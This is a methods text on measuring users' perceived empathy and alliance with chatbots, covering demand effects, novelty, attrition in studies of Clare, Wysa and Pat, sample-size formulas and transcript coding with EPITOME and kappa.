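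In a masked comparison, neither the users nor the staff who deal with them know which version each user has. This is easy when comparing an old chatbot with a new one, because both can carry the same truthful AI label. Comparing a chatbot with people is harder. To separate the effect of the replies from the effect of the label, the study must show both human and AI replies under each label, and the timing and style of the messages must not reveal who wrote them. Results under truthful labels still matter most for claims about ordinary use, where users will know they are talking to an AI.

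### Measuring the influence that remains

Researchers should measure expectations before people first see the chatbot, preferably some days earlier, among questions on other subjects. The answers are most useful when random assignment can't balance expectations, for example when users chose their own version or when a company compares this year's ratings with last year's. Raveendhran and Foulk note that expectations of AI may shift as people gain experience with it. A chatbot's ratings could then fall even if the chatbot hasn't become worse. The final questionnaire should ask how understood users felt, not whether the chatbot understood them better than expected.

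A deliberate-demand condition measures how much a hint about the expected result can change users' ratings. Researchers randomly assign users to one of two groups, then tell one group that the research team expects high ratings for the version being tested and the other that it expects low ones.

| Version | Expect high ratings | No hint | Expect low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
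| New | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Without hints, the new version leads by 0.5. In the worst case, accidental cues in the ordinary study encouraged users of the new version to rate it highly and users of the old version to rate it poorly. To allow for this, the researchers compare the new version under the low hint with the old version under the high hint, and the new version still leads by 0.2. If the lead had disappeared, demand alone could have produced the original 0.5. The method assumes that the accidental cues were no stronger than the explicit hints, and that people don't respond to a hint by doing the opposite.

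The bias from demand characteristics may be small. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a test with more than 12,000 participants in which telling them the hypothesis did not change the results. This is reassuring for experiments in general, but many people find it harder to be blunt about a chatbot that has just comforted them than about a policy or a product, so a company should still run its own test.

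At the end of a study, researchers usually ask participants what they think it was about, starting with an open question and becoming more specific. The answers are only partly reliable. In one study that Corneille and Lush describe, researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none later admitted knowing it. Participants who guess correctly may have worked out the purpose only when asked. Dropping them can also bias the comparison if one version makes the purpose more obvious than the other. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report separately whether the difference between versions is larger among those who guessed correctly.

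## Accounting for novelty and drop-out

A chatbot's average rating can change because users get used to it or because some of them stop answering. The first cause is a novelty effect, a temporary change in ratings or use caused by a system being new to the user. The second is attrition, the loss of participants between the first and last measurement, which can change the average even if nobody's rating changes. If a company's average alliance score falls from 3.8 in the first week to 3.4 in the fifth, the company needs to know whether the same people answered both times.

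### How novelty changes a first rating

Researchers mostly worry that novelty inflates users' ratings of a system. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which people working with a chatbot lost interest after the second session. A chatbot that asks a thoughtful question can seem remarkable at first but formulaic after it has asked much the same question four times in a week.

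Novelty can also lower a first rating, because people may not yet know what to do with the system. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant understood the exercises better as the sessions went on. Another felt better prepared but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable. On an alliance questionnaire, the second participant might rate agreement on tasks higher but gaining new ways of looking at a problem lower.

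A user's first rating of a system may partly reflect their experience with another one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a new one. At first, they carried over their perceptions of their own companion to the new one. In the second week, the gap between their ratings of the two widened significantly on 16 of 22 measures.

### Four weeks with warmer and colder versions

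The best evidence on novelty comes from an experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

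| Rating | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 11 points higher in the first conversation | Lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Still no clear difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10 points higher on average | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster for warmer versions |
| Sad when conversations end | 6 points higher on average | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster for warmer versions |

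As the novelty wore off, engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warmer versions and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing between them. A company that compared the two styles on the first day would have overestimated the long-term advantage of warmth almost threefold.

The fall in feeling understood matters most for perceived-empathy scales. At 1.7 points a week, a score collected in week four would be about 5 points lower than one collected in week one. If a company measured its old chatbot after a month of use and its new one after a few days, the new one could score 5 points higher without being any better.

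Kirk and colleagues mainly asked whether liking an AI and wanting it can diverge, as they do in some addictions, and found that on average they did. People found the warmer versions less engaging over time but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. However, sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a response to the study ending.

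The evidence that liking and wanting diverge within individuals is weaker. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their own trends and found that 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. But wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown this combination. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, and the 23.0% probably includes many people whose ratings just fluctuated. The randomized comparison is more convincing, since the combination was somewhat more common with the warmer versions.

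Attrition is a minor problem in this experiment, because 89% of participants completed it and participants rated about 19 of their 20 conversations on average. This retention also makes the experiment unlike an ordinary app, where someone bored by the third day would leave and never give a low rating in week four.

### Other studies that followed users

In studies of other chatbots, perceptions have moved in different directions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarizes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They became less attracted to it as a social partner and disclosed less to it, and at the end they didn't see it as a friend. In research on 28 new users of the companion app Replika, by contrast, relationships formed gradually over 12 weeks. Replika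 may have been a better companion, or five-minute conversations on a researcher's instructions may make it hard to form a relationship. Both systems have changed or dated so much that these results are mainly useful as a reason not to assume perceptions will move in a particular direction.

After interviewing students about Woebot and Wysa, Xu and colleagues had 56 people use Wysa and another mental health chatbot, Youper, over four weeks. A summary of *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance* on the website CHI 2026 map reports that users' relationship with the chatbots had two main parts, emotional support and help with goals, and that users' control over the conversation also contributed. Trust and satisfaction accompanied good support but didn't separately explain the relationship.

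The two parts might well change at different speeds. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warmth faded while the warmer and colder versions stayed equally helpful. An average over both parts could hide a fall in one and a rise in the other, so researchers who repeat a questionnaire should report its subscales at every wave. In a study like this one, where each person tries two chatbots in turn, half the participants should start with each. Otherwise, the novelty or confusion of a first encounter would affect the ratings of only one chatbot.

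### When the people answering change

In a hypothetical group of 100 new chatbot users, 60 rate their alliance with the chatbot at 4 and 40 rate it at 2, for a mean of 3.2. Four weeks later, 50 of the satisfied users and 10 of the dissatisfied ones are still answering, and each gives the same rating as before. The mean is now 3.67. Even if all 60 remaining respondents had lowered their rating by 0.3, the mean would still have risen.

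Users may drop out for reasons other than dissatisfaction. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports that alliance ratings rose in a study of the mental health chatbot Ash. It points out that people might drop out because they feel particularly bad or because they feel well enough to stop. Attrition can therefore raise or lower the mean rating, and researchers can't tell which from the drop-out rate.

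### Clare

Results can be confusing, as in research on the chatbot Clare. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed Clare users for eight weeks. Its introduction gives an early WAI-SR mean of 3.76 for the cohort, which had 527 people at sign-up. According to the earlier paper, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, that mean comes from the 348 active users who completed the questionnaire after three to five days. By week four, 53 of them met the study's requirements, and by week eight only 21 did.

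| Group | Days 3–5 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active users (348) | 3.76 | – | – |
| In the four-week sample (53) | 3.20 | 3.40 | – |
| In the eight-week sample (21) | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.34 |
| Not in the four-week sample (295) | 3.86 (calculated) | Unknown | Unknown |

Alliance ratings rose by 0.20 among the 53 people who stayed for four weeks and by 0.43 among the 21 who stayed for eight weeks. The mean across everyone remaining at each wave still fell, from 3.76 to 3.40 and then 3.34, because the group of people answering changed.

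The 295 missing people must have averaged about 3.86 at the start to bring the overall mean up to 3.76. Judging by first ratings, then, those who left had been more enthusiastic than those who stayed, contrary to the usual assumption that unhappy users leave. Distress may explain part of the difference, since more anxious and depressed users gave Clare higher ratings (a correlation of 0.37) and were also more likely to leave. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.66-point gap. The rest is unexplained, but some people may have agreed with the questionnaire's statements without much thought and then lost interest, while those who took the exercises seriously may have judged them more strictly.

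The two rising rows do not establish that the alliance deepens with use. The 53 people gained an average of 0.20 points, or 10.6 points in total, and an average loss of 0.04 points among the 295 others would cancel that gain. People who had stopped using a chatbot could easily have thought at least that much less of it four weeks later. The gain among the 53 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.42.

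These figures assume that the smaller groups were part of the larger ones, as the study says, but its table of participants doesn't quite fit that. The table lists no Germans in the four-week sample and three in the eight-week sample, although everyone in the second should also be in the first. It also lists 18 people with only a middle-school education at sign-up and 46 a few days later. The baseline paper describes both those who finished and those who left as starting with a strong alliance, which is hard to reconcile with a first rating of 2.91 among the 21. The calculated 3.86 is therefore only as reliable as the published counts and means.

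Use of Clare fell while ratings rose. The 53 participants sent an average of 10.0 messages in the first week and 2.7 in the fourth, and their calls dropped from 1.8 to 0.4 a week. Those who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.36. Perhaps people who felt misunderstood had to write more, or people who felt helped had less need to. With so few participants the correlations are imprecise, but they don't support the idea that heavy use indicates a strong alliance.

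### Wysa and Pat

In 2021 the app Wysa, which then gave prewritten replies, invited 67,215 new users to rate their alliance with it. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the 1,205 who completed the questionnaire and had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Their mean rating was 3.64, and the 226 who answered again three days later had a mean of 3.75.

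Beatty and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company, conclude that alliance scores improved over time, although the difference was not statistically significant. They compare the 226 people who came back with all 1,205 and don't give the first mean for the 226 alone. If that group's mean had been 3.75 both times, the other 979 people would have averaged 3.61 at the start. A gap of 0.14 points between people who came back and people who didn't could therefore produce the whole increase, and the gap in the Clare study was more than four times as large. Three days is also too short for a new app to become familiar.

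Mean alliance scores for Pat, an AI agent that supports parents between sessions of a therapist-led course, were 4.10 in week 4, 4.10 in week 8 and 4.04 in week 12, but they came from 54, 43 and 20 parents, who were mostly not the same people. Of the 88 parents who took part, 59 gave one rating, 29 gave two and nobody gave three. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* nevertheless concludes that parents formed a strong alliance early and maintained it.

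The last two waves of ratings come from different versions of the course. The first two groups of parents took a 12-week version, and later groups took an 8-week version with nine more optional modules. The week-12 score therefore can't show what happened to the parents who rated Pat in week 8, because their course had already ended. At most 29 of the 63 later ratings can be compared with an earlier rating from the same parent. Those pairs would be the best evidence of whether any parent's alliance changed, but the published analysis treats the waves as separate groups.

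Parents may also have scored Pat highly because they credited it with some of the work of a human therapist, who assigned modules at each weekly meeting and discussed them at the next. Participants may be less likely to drop out when someone expects them to turn up, but people who use an app alone don't get that benefit.

### Timing the ratings

People should use a chatbot enough to have something to judge before they first rate it. Clare's users could give their first rating after little more than an onboarding call of three to six minutes. For a support chatbot, a rating is more informative after about the third conversation, on a separate day from the first. But people who dislike the chatbot may have stopped using it by then. The company can partly make up for this by asking everyone a single question after the first conversation and giving the full scale later. The answers to that question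 will at least show how people who left early differed from those who stayed.

Researchers should send later questionnaires at fixed intervals after each person starts, such as two, four and eight weeks, each with a deadline of a few days. In the Clare study, people could fill in a questionnaire after its scheduled date, and the baseline paper's timetable lists the "week 8" measurement at day 76, nearly eleven weeks in. Someone who answers that late has had a different amount of experience, so researchers should record the date of each response and the number of conversations the person has had by then.

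If scores change between fixed waves, the cause may be novelty, but it may also be that people have seen the questions before or that the season has changed. To rule out these other causes, the company can randomly assign some people to start using the AI four weeks later than others, then have both groups complete the scale for the first time in the same week. If nearly everyone in both groups answers, any difference beyond chance comes from the extra four weeks of use.

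Comparing an old version with a new one has a similar problem. Existing users find only the new version novel, and some will dislike it just because they are used to the old one. The fairest test is to randomly assign new users to one version and keep them on it until the ratings settle.

### Asking the people who quit

Most of the studies above have no data on people after they stop using the chatbot. In the Clare study this was partly by design, because participants had to interact with Clare at least once between questionnaires. This excluded anyone who gave up on Clare in the second week, even if they were willing to explain why in the fourth.

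*Living with AI Companions* (2026) handled drop-out better in its study of users of the companion app Character.AI. Of 1,182 people, 439 completed a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. The researchers kept these 108 in the main analysis, recorded their chatbot use as zero, and checked that the results held without them.

When someone stops using an AI, it makes sense to record their use as zero, but not their perceived-empathy score. They may have felt perfectly well understood and stopped because they were busy. Researchers should ask them to rate the last conversations they had, note how long ago those were, and ask for the main reason they stopped. Payment shouldn't depend on continued use, and the survey invitation has to reach people outside the app.

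Following up with everyone who quit is expensive, but a random sample may be enough. If 300 people have left, the company could pick 60 of them at random and contact them with personal messages, phone calls and the offer of a larger payment. Forty-five answers from that group are more useful than 45 replies to a mass email, which are likely to come from people who are unusually fond of the chatbot or unusually annoyed with it.

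### Models and bounds for missing ratings

Some scores will still be missing. A mixed-effects model uses every rating people did give to estimate how ratings change on average across the whole group, while allowing each person their own starting level. Analyzing only people who answered every time is a common mistake, because it discards the earlier ratings of everyone who left.

A simpler regression shows roughly how this helps. The published statistics for Clare imply that the 53 people's two ratings correlated at about 0.68, so those who started high tended to gain less or lose a little. The people who left averaged 3.86 at the start, and the regression predicts a rating of about 3.91 for them four weeks later, a gain of 0.05. The estimated gain for all 348 people is then 0.07, about a third of the 0.20 gain among those who stayed.

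In the Clare study, mixed-effects models and the simpler analysis showed WAI-SR scores changing in the same direction. For the mARM, the other alliance scale, the models suggested little change, whereas the 21 people who stayed to the end had gained 0.22 points. Reporting only those 21 people's mARM scores would have suggested that the alliance was growing.

All these models assume that people who dropped out would have given similar later ratings to people who stayed and had the same earlier ratings. This is doubtful for chatbots, because people often quit right after something goes wrong, before their next rating. *Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which models both who returns and how they answer. The correction is most trustworthy when some factor, such as a randomly assigned number of reminders, affects whether people return but not how they answer. Without such a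 factor, it depends heavily on assumptions about how the data are distributed.

If all 295 missing Clare users had given a 1 in week four, the overall mean would have been 1.37, and if all had given a 5, it would have been 4.76. These bounds are so far apart that they mostly show how little is known about the mean without the missing ratings. A table of means under more plausible assumptions is easier to use.

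| Average change among the 295 who left | Average change for all 348 |
|---|---|
| +0.20, the same as those who stayed | +0.20 |
| +0.05, as the regression predicts | +0.07 |
| None | +0.03 |
| −0.04 | 0.00 |
| −0.50 | −0.39 |

Readers can decide which row they believe. When a loss as small as 0.04 among leavers would reverse a conclusion, the company should limit its claim to people who were still using the chatbot, or leave the claim out. The conclusion would be fairly safe if leavers would have had to lose a whole point to reverse it.

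### Recording changes to the system

The effect of an update in the middle of a study can be mistaken for a novelty effect. If everyone starts in the same week and the company replaces the underlying model in week three, a fall in ratings in week four could come from boredom or from the new model. Clare's developer made minor software updates during the study. Schäfer and colleagues report that these didn't affect the language model, the therapeutic content or the safeguards, but further details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the updates affected ratings.

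The simplest solution is to keep the AI version fixed until the last survey wave. When a safety problem makes that impossible, researchers should log the model, instructions and memory settings used in every conversation, with the date of each change. Recruiting people over several months also helps, because an update then reaches some users in their first week and others in their fifth. If everyone's ratings shift around the date of the update, that suggests the update is responsible, whereas a shift after a similar number of weeks of use suggests novelty. For updates that aren't urgent, a company can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version and compare their ratings with those of users who get the new one.

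## Choosing a sample size

How many people a company should survey depends on what it wants to learn. A sample large enough to estimate one chatbot's average score may be far too small to show that a new version scores higher than the old one. Adding people hardly helps if they all rate the same conversation. The sample sizes below count only people who complete the study, so a company that expects to lose a third of its participants has to recruit 1.5 times the number listed.

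### Estimating one average

For a single average, the company first chooses a margin of error *E*, the distance from the average to either end of its 95% confidence interval. If SD is the standard deviation of people's scores, the number of people it needs is

*n* = (1.96 × SD / *E*)²

Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample. With a standard deviation of 1.0, which is realistic for bond scores on the WAI-SR, a margin of 0.2 requires 97 people and a margin of 0.1 requires 385.

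The formula can also give the margin of error for a given sample size. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, 130 people rated their alliance with the chatbot at 4.75 out of 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the margin is 0.18. That is precise enough to describe people who finished the conversation, but the researchers excluded anyone who broke it off.

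### Comparing two versions

A comparison needs more people because both averages are uncertain. For a true difference of *d* standard deviations,

*n* per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference is *d*. Suppose the company hopes to raise perceived empathy from 5.3 to 5.8, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. Then *d* is 0.4, and the company needs 98 people per version. To detect half that improvement, it needs 392 per version.

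The hard part is choosing *d*. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of chatbots' communication style, puts the typical effect of style on trust and satisfaction at 0.25 to 0.40. The researchers calculated that they would need 170 to 180 people per condition to detect an effect of 0.30. They recruited 470 people for three conditions, or about 157 each, which lowers the power to roughly 76%. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) recommend treating published effects as upper bounds and planning for the smallest difference that would matter. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn that even the smallest difference that would matter may be larger than the true difference. A company that would ignore a smaller improvement can accept that risk, as long as it doesn't take a significant result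 at face value.

Many studies of interactive systems are too small to detect any of these differences. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, which found a median of 20 participants. If those 20 are split evenly between two versions, the study has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. *It makes you think* (2025), which had 12 people per condition, reports that its questionnaires could reliably detect only differences of 1.2 standard deviations or more, and the observed differences were below 0.5. Larger studies are feasible. In a single-session experiment that accompanied their four-week one, Kirk and colleagues had at least 300 people per version, enough to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations between any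 two versions.

Measuring change within the same people takes fewer participants. *Bloom* (2025), a study of behavior-change software, reports that detecting an effect of 0.3 would take 352 people when comparing two conditions but only 90 when measuring change within each person. A company could similarly use fewer participants by having everyone try both versions, though this would strengthen demand characteristics.

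A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two versions are equally good. The Amanda trial found no significant difference between the chatbot and a writing exercise on most outcomes, and concluded that they were comparably effective. Its power calculation assumed a "small" effect of η² = 0.1, but by the trial's own benchmarks a small effect is 0.01 and a medium one is 0.06. A single comparison between groups the size of the trial's has 80% power only for differences of about 0.35 standard deviations or more. Estimating a difference to within 0.2 standard deviations takes about 193 people per version, according to the formula in Naqvi and colleagues' paper.

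### Why small studies exaggerate

Small studies miss many real differences, and they tend to overestimate those they find, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. The table assumes a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

| People per version | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
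| 100 | 56% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 175 | 80% | 0.21 | 0.34 |

With 20 people per version, the average significant result is 2.6 times the true difference. Gelman and Carlin call this multiple the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power and starts to be a problem when power falls below 50%.

The error can spread to the next study. A company that plans for a published difference of 0.78 will recruit 26 people per version. If the true difference is 0.3, the study will have only 19% power. For the same reason, Naqvi and colleagues advise using a pilot study to estimate the spread of scores and the drop-out rate, but not the effect.

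Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, objects to exaggeration ratios and prefers to teach researchers about the smallest difference that can reach significance, shown in the third column of the table. In a reply published with the post, Gelman defends the ratios and recommends simulating a study before collecting any data. The third column is practical because researchers can calculate it without guessing the true difference. If a company sees 0.62 there and expects an improvement of about 0.3, it knows that the study is too small.

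### Testing a prediction

To test whether scores predict something else, such as how long people keep using a chatbot, researchers usually look for a correlation *r*. The number of people they need is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh *r*)² + 3

The inverse hyperbolic tangent (atanh) converts correlations to a scale where their sampling error is roughly normal. Detecting a correlation of 0.28 with 80% power takes about 98 people, and detecting 0.18 takes about 240.

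Smaller samples estimate correlations less precisely. Clare's study retained 53 people at four weeks and 21 at eight weeks. An observed correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.51 with 53 people, and from −0.17 to 0.63 with 21. With 21 people, the scale could be a strong predictor or predict slightly in the wrong direction.

Less reliable measures require a larger sample. If the scale and the criterion both have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.28 shrinks to about 0.224 in the data, and detecting it takes 154 people instead of 98. A larger sample doesn't help if the criterion doesn't vary. The researchers in the Amanda trial gave all 130 conversations the top mark for empathy, so those marks can't show whether users' ratings track empathic behavior.

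### Testing a scale's structure

Factor analysis has no comparably simple formula for sample size. The guidelines *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* cite a grading in which 100 people is poor, 200 is fair and 300 is good, but add that the properties of the items matter more. Brooks et al. (2023) summarize simulation research which found that as few as 60 people may be enough in the best conditions, when each factor has at least seven items and explains them well.

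Researchers can at least calculate how precisely they will know the correlations between items, which the analysis depends on. On the atanh scale,

margin of error = 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)

An average correlation of 0.45 between items has an interval from 0.30 to 0.58 with 130 people, and from 0.35 to 0.54 with 300.

These are roughly the figures for the Amanda trial, whose researchers wrote 17 items on the chatbot's therapeutic skills, including its empathic tone, the usefulness of its solutions and how human-like it was. An exploratory factor analysis of 130 users' answers found one factor. The researchers dropped one item and kept the other 16, which had loadings above 0.3. Together, the 16 items had an alpha of 0.93, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.45.

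The sample is large enough to support the conclusion that users' answers mostly reflect one general impression of Amanda, because a single factor with 17 items is relatively easy to detect. It is too small to rule out a minor second factor, such as one for empathy apart from usefulness, or to decide which weak items to keep. An item that loads at 0.3 in this sample could easily load at 0.2 or 0.4 in the next.

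A larger sample of Amanda's users wouldn't fix the problem with the dropped item, "The chatbot took too long to respond". Nearly everyone disagreed with it (the mean was 1.20 out of 5), and an item that everyone answers alike can't correlate with anything. It might be one of the most informative items for a slower chatbot.

Using only the chatbot arm was reasonable, since the writing group answered different questions, but the researchers needed a second sample to confirm the structure. *Development and Validation of the Large Language Model Privacy Concern Assessment Questionnaire* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explored the structure of the questionnaire's six items with 121 people and tested it on 240 others. Two closely related factors fitted the second group's answers significantly better than one.

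### What five or eight people can show

In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that detects emotion in a user's face and passes the result to a chatbot. Five colleagues from their lab talked to it for five minutes about pictures they had just seen, then filled in PETS. Alpha was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.97, so the scale's reliability could have been anywhere from very poor to excellent. If PETS scores have a standard deviation of 20, the average of five people has a margin of error of about 25 points either way on a 100-point scale.

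Stacchio and colleagues call their results formative and say they don't generalize. But they also conclude that the facial information seems to improve perceived empathy. The study couldn't have shown this, because nobody used the chatbot without that information.

Five people are more useful for finding faults. The chance that at least one of *n* people runs into a problem that affects a share *p* of users is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five people, that is 83% if the problem affects 30% of users, and 23% if it affects 5%. One problem with using PETS in this study was that people gave low and scattered ratings to the items on understanding their goals and intentions, probably because talking about pictures involved no particular goal.

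In *Measuring Perceived Empathy in Generative AI*, Jordan (2025) had eight people play Sam, a teacher with anxiety and burnout, in a conversation with ChatGPT. Jordan used their PETS responses mainly to prompt reflection and to compare with what they said in an interview. Eight is just below the range of 9 to 20 interviews that Naqvi and colleagues give as typical for a fairly uniform group.

Six of the eight rated ChatGPT's interest in them in the top quarter of the scale, and two in the bottom quarter. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of all users who would give such high ratings could be anywhere from about 41% to 93%. The interviews offer better evidence. Trust ratings ranged across the whole scale, and some participants explained that ChatGPT reflected their feelings well but that they didn't trust it because it wasn't a person. This is another reason to report the PETS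 trust item separately. Jordan also observes that the men gave lower scores, but three men and five women are too few to generalize from.

### Many ratings from few people

A study can look large because each participant gives many ratings. Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, and the design effect shows how much this reduces the information in them:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

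Here *m* is the number of ratings per person, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose 20 people each rate 30 replies from a chatbot, and the ICC is 0.4. The design effect is 12.6, so the 600 ratings contain about as much information about the average user as one rating each from 48 people. Treating the 600 ratings as independent would make the margin of error about 3.5 times too small. Even if these 20 people rated many more replies, their ratings would never contain more information about the average user than 50 independent ratings.

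*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) avoided this mistake. Its 34 participants each made several choices between two options, and its power calculation counted participants instead of choices. The calculation assumed a preference of about 74%, but the observed preference was 62%, which would take about 134 participants to detect by the same method. The paper therefore presents the 62% preference as descriptive.

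Repeated ratings are more valuable when each person rates both versions, because a person's tendency to give high marks then raises both scores and cancels out of the difference between them.

### Sampling conversations and systems

The same problem arises when many people rate one conversation. Suppose the average PETS score per conversation has a standard deviation of 8 points across a chatbot's conversations, and different people's scores for the same conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points.

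| Design | Ratings | Margin of error for the chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people rate one conversation | 1,000 | 16 points |
| 200 people rate 50 conversations, four people for each | 200 | 3.5 points |

The thousand ratings of this one conversation provide only about as much information as seven independent ratings. They measure very precisely how people rate that conversation, but it may have been an unusually good one.

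*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of experiencing one conversation rather than another from the effect of deploying one system rather than another. A company deciding on a release needs to know the effect of deployment, so it has to sample conversations as well as people. A study in which users have their own conversations samples both at once, but only within the topics it allows. For example, Jordan's eight participants all had Sam's problems. A company should draw topics from real use, including rare, serious ones.

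A company choosing between two versions of its own chatbot doesn't need to sample other systems. A broader claim, such as that warm chatbots seem more empathic than neutral ones, requires testing several chatbots of each kind, no matter how many users take part. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) partly addresses this by randomly varying whether its chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. An effect that appears with both models is less likely to be a quirk of one, but two models from the same developer are still a small sample.

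### Large samples of volunteers

A very large sample can mislead in the opposite way, by giving a precise estimate of the wrong average. Suppose a company invites 250,000 users to rate its chatbot and 50,000 do so. Their mean is 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the margin of error is less than 0.01. If the other 200,000 would have averaged 3.5, the mean for all users is 3.6, and the company's figure is wrong by more than 40 times its stated margin. The size of the error is

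bias = share who did not answer × (mean of those who answered − mean of those who did not)

This formula doesn't include the number of answers. The very precise mean from Woebot's 36,070 respondents has the same weakness. Recruiting more volunteers through the same channels doesn't help either. Zhou and colleagues recruited through a university, LinkedIn and a research registry, and 88% of the 361 people in their final sample had at least a bachelor's degree. A larger sample from the same places would probably be just as educated.

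As with people who have quit, following up a random sample works better. If 360 of 400 randomly chosen users answered, the margin of error would be about 0.10. If the 40 who didn't answer would have scored half a point lower than the rest, the bias would be only 0.05.

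## Testing scores against behavior

A larger sample makes an average rating more precise, but the rating still measures only users' opinions. Researchers can check those opinions against what the chatbot did, such as whether it asked about the user's feelings, or against what the user did, such as whether they came back. The two checks can give different results. For example, people may return every evening to a chatbot that never asks about their feelings.

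### Coding what the chatbot did

Researchers code a transcript by defining acts in advance and marking where each occurs. Many have coded empathy with EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for peer support on sites such as Reddit. Coders score each reply from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong) on three acts. The invented examples below are replies to someone who has spent every evening alone since moving to a new city.

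| Act | What the coder looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Warmth, compassion or concern | "I'm so sorry, that sounds hard." |
| Interpretation | An understanding of the person's experience and feelings | "You must miss having friends nearby." |
| Exploration | An attempt to find out more about them | "What do you miss most in the evenings?" |

Telling a weak exploration from a strong one takes judgment. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supporter who asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts all called this a weak exploration because it was superficial and left the work to the person in need, but a crowdworker gave it the top score.

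EPITOME scores each reply separately, so a chatbot could get top scores while saying much the same thing every time. AI replies can be well liked and still follow a template, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). Coders should therefore also look for repetition across a user's conversations.

### How far coders agree

Two coders will agree on some replies by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

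κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 replies explored the user's feelings. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80% of the replies. Each coder says yes 30% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22) by the most that was possible (1 − 0.58 = 0.42), which gives 0.52.

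Kappa can also be low when the coders are competent. If a chatbot comforts the user in nearly every reply, each coder might mark comfort in 95 out of 100 replies and disagree with the other on 10. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. To find out whether the coders can recognize comfort, the researchers have to add replies that lack it.

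For scores from 0 to 2, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kumar and colleagues used quadratic weights, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2.

In their study, the language model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but crowdworkers had a median kappa of only 0.33 with the experts. The crowdworkers were also too generous, giving higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In the EPITOME conversations, the crowdworkers had received an hour of training but still found strong interpretations in 50% of cases, compared with 20% for the experts. In another set of conversations, when the experts judged a supporter dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding 48% of the time. In 2026, Chi and colleagues found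 a similar weakness in lay raters, who missed many of the endorsements that clinically trained raters identified.

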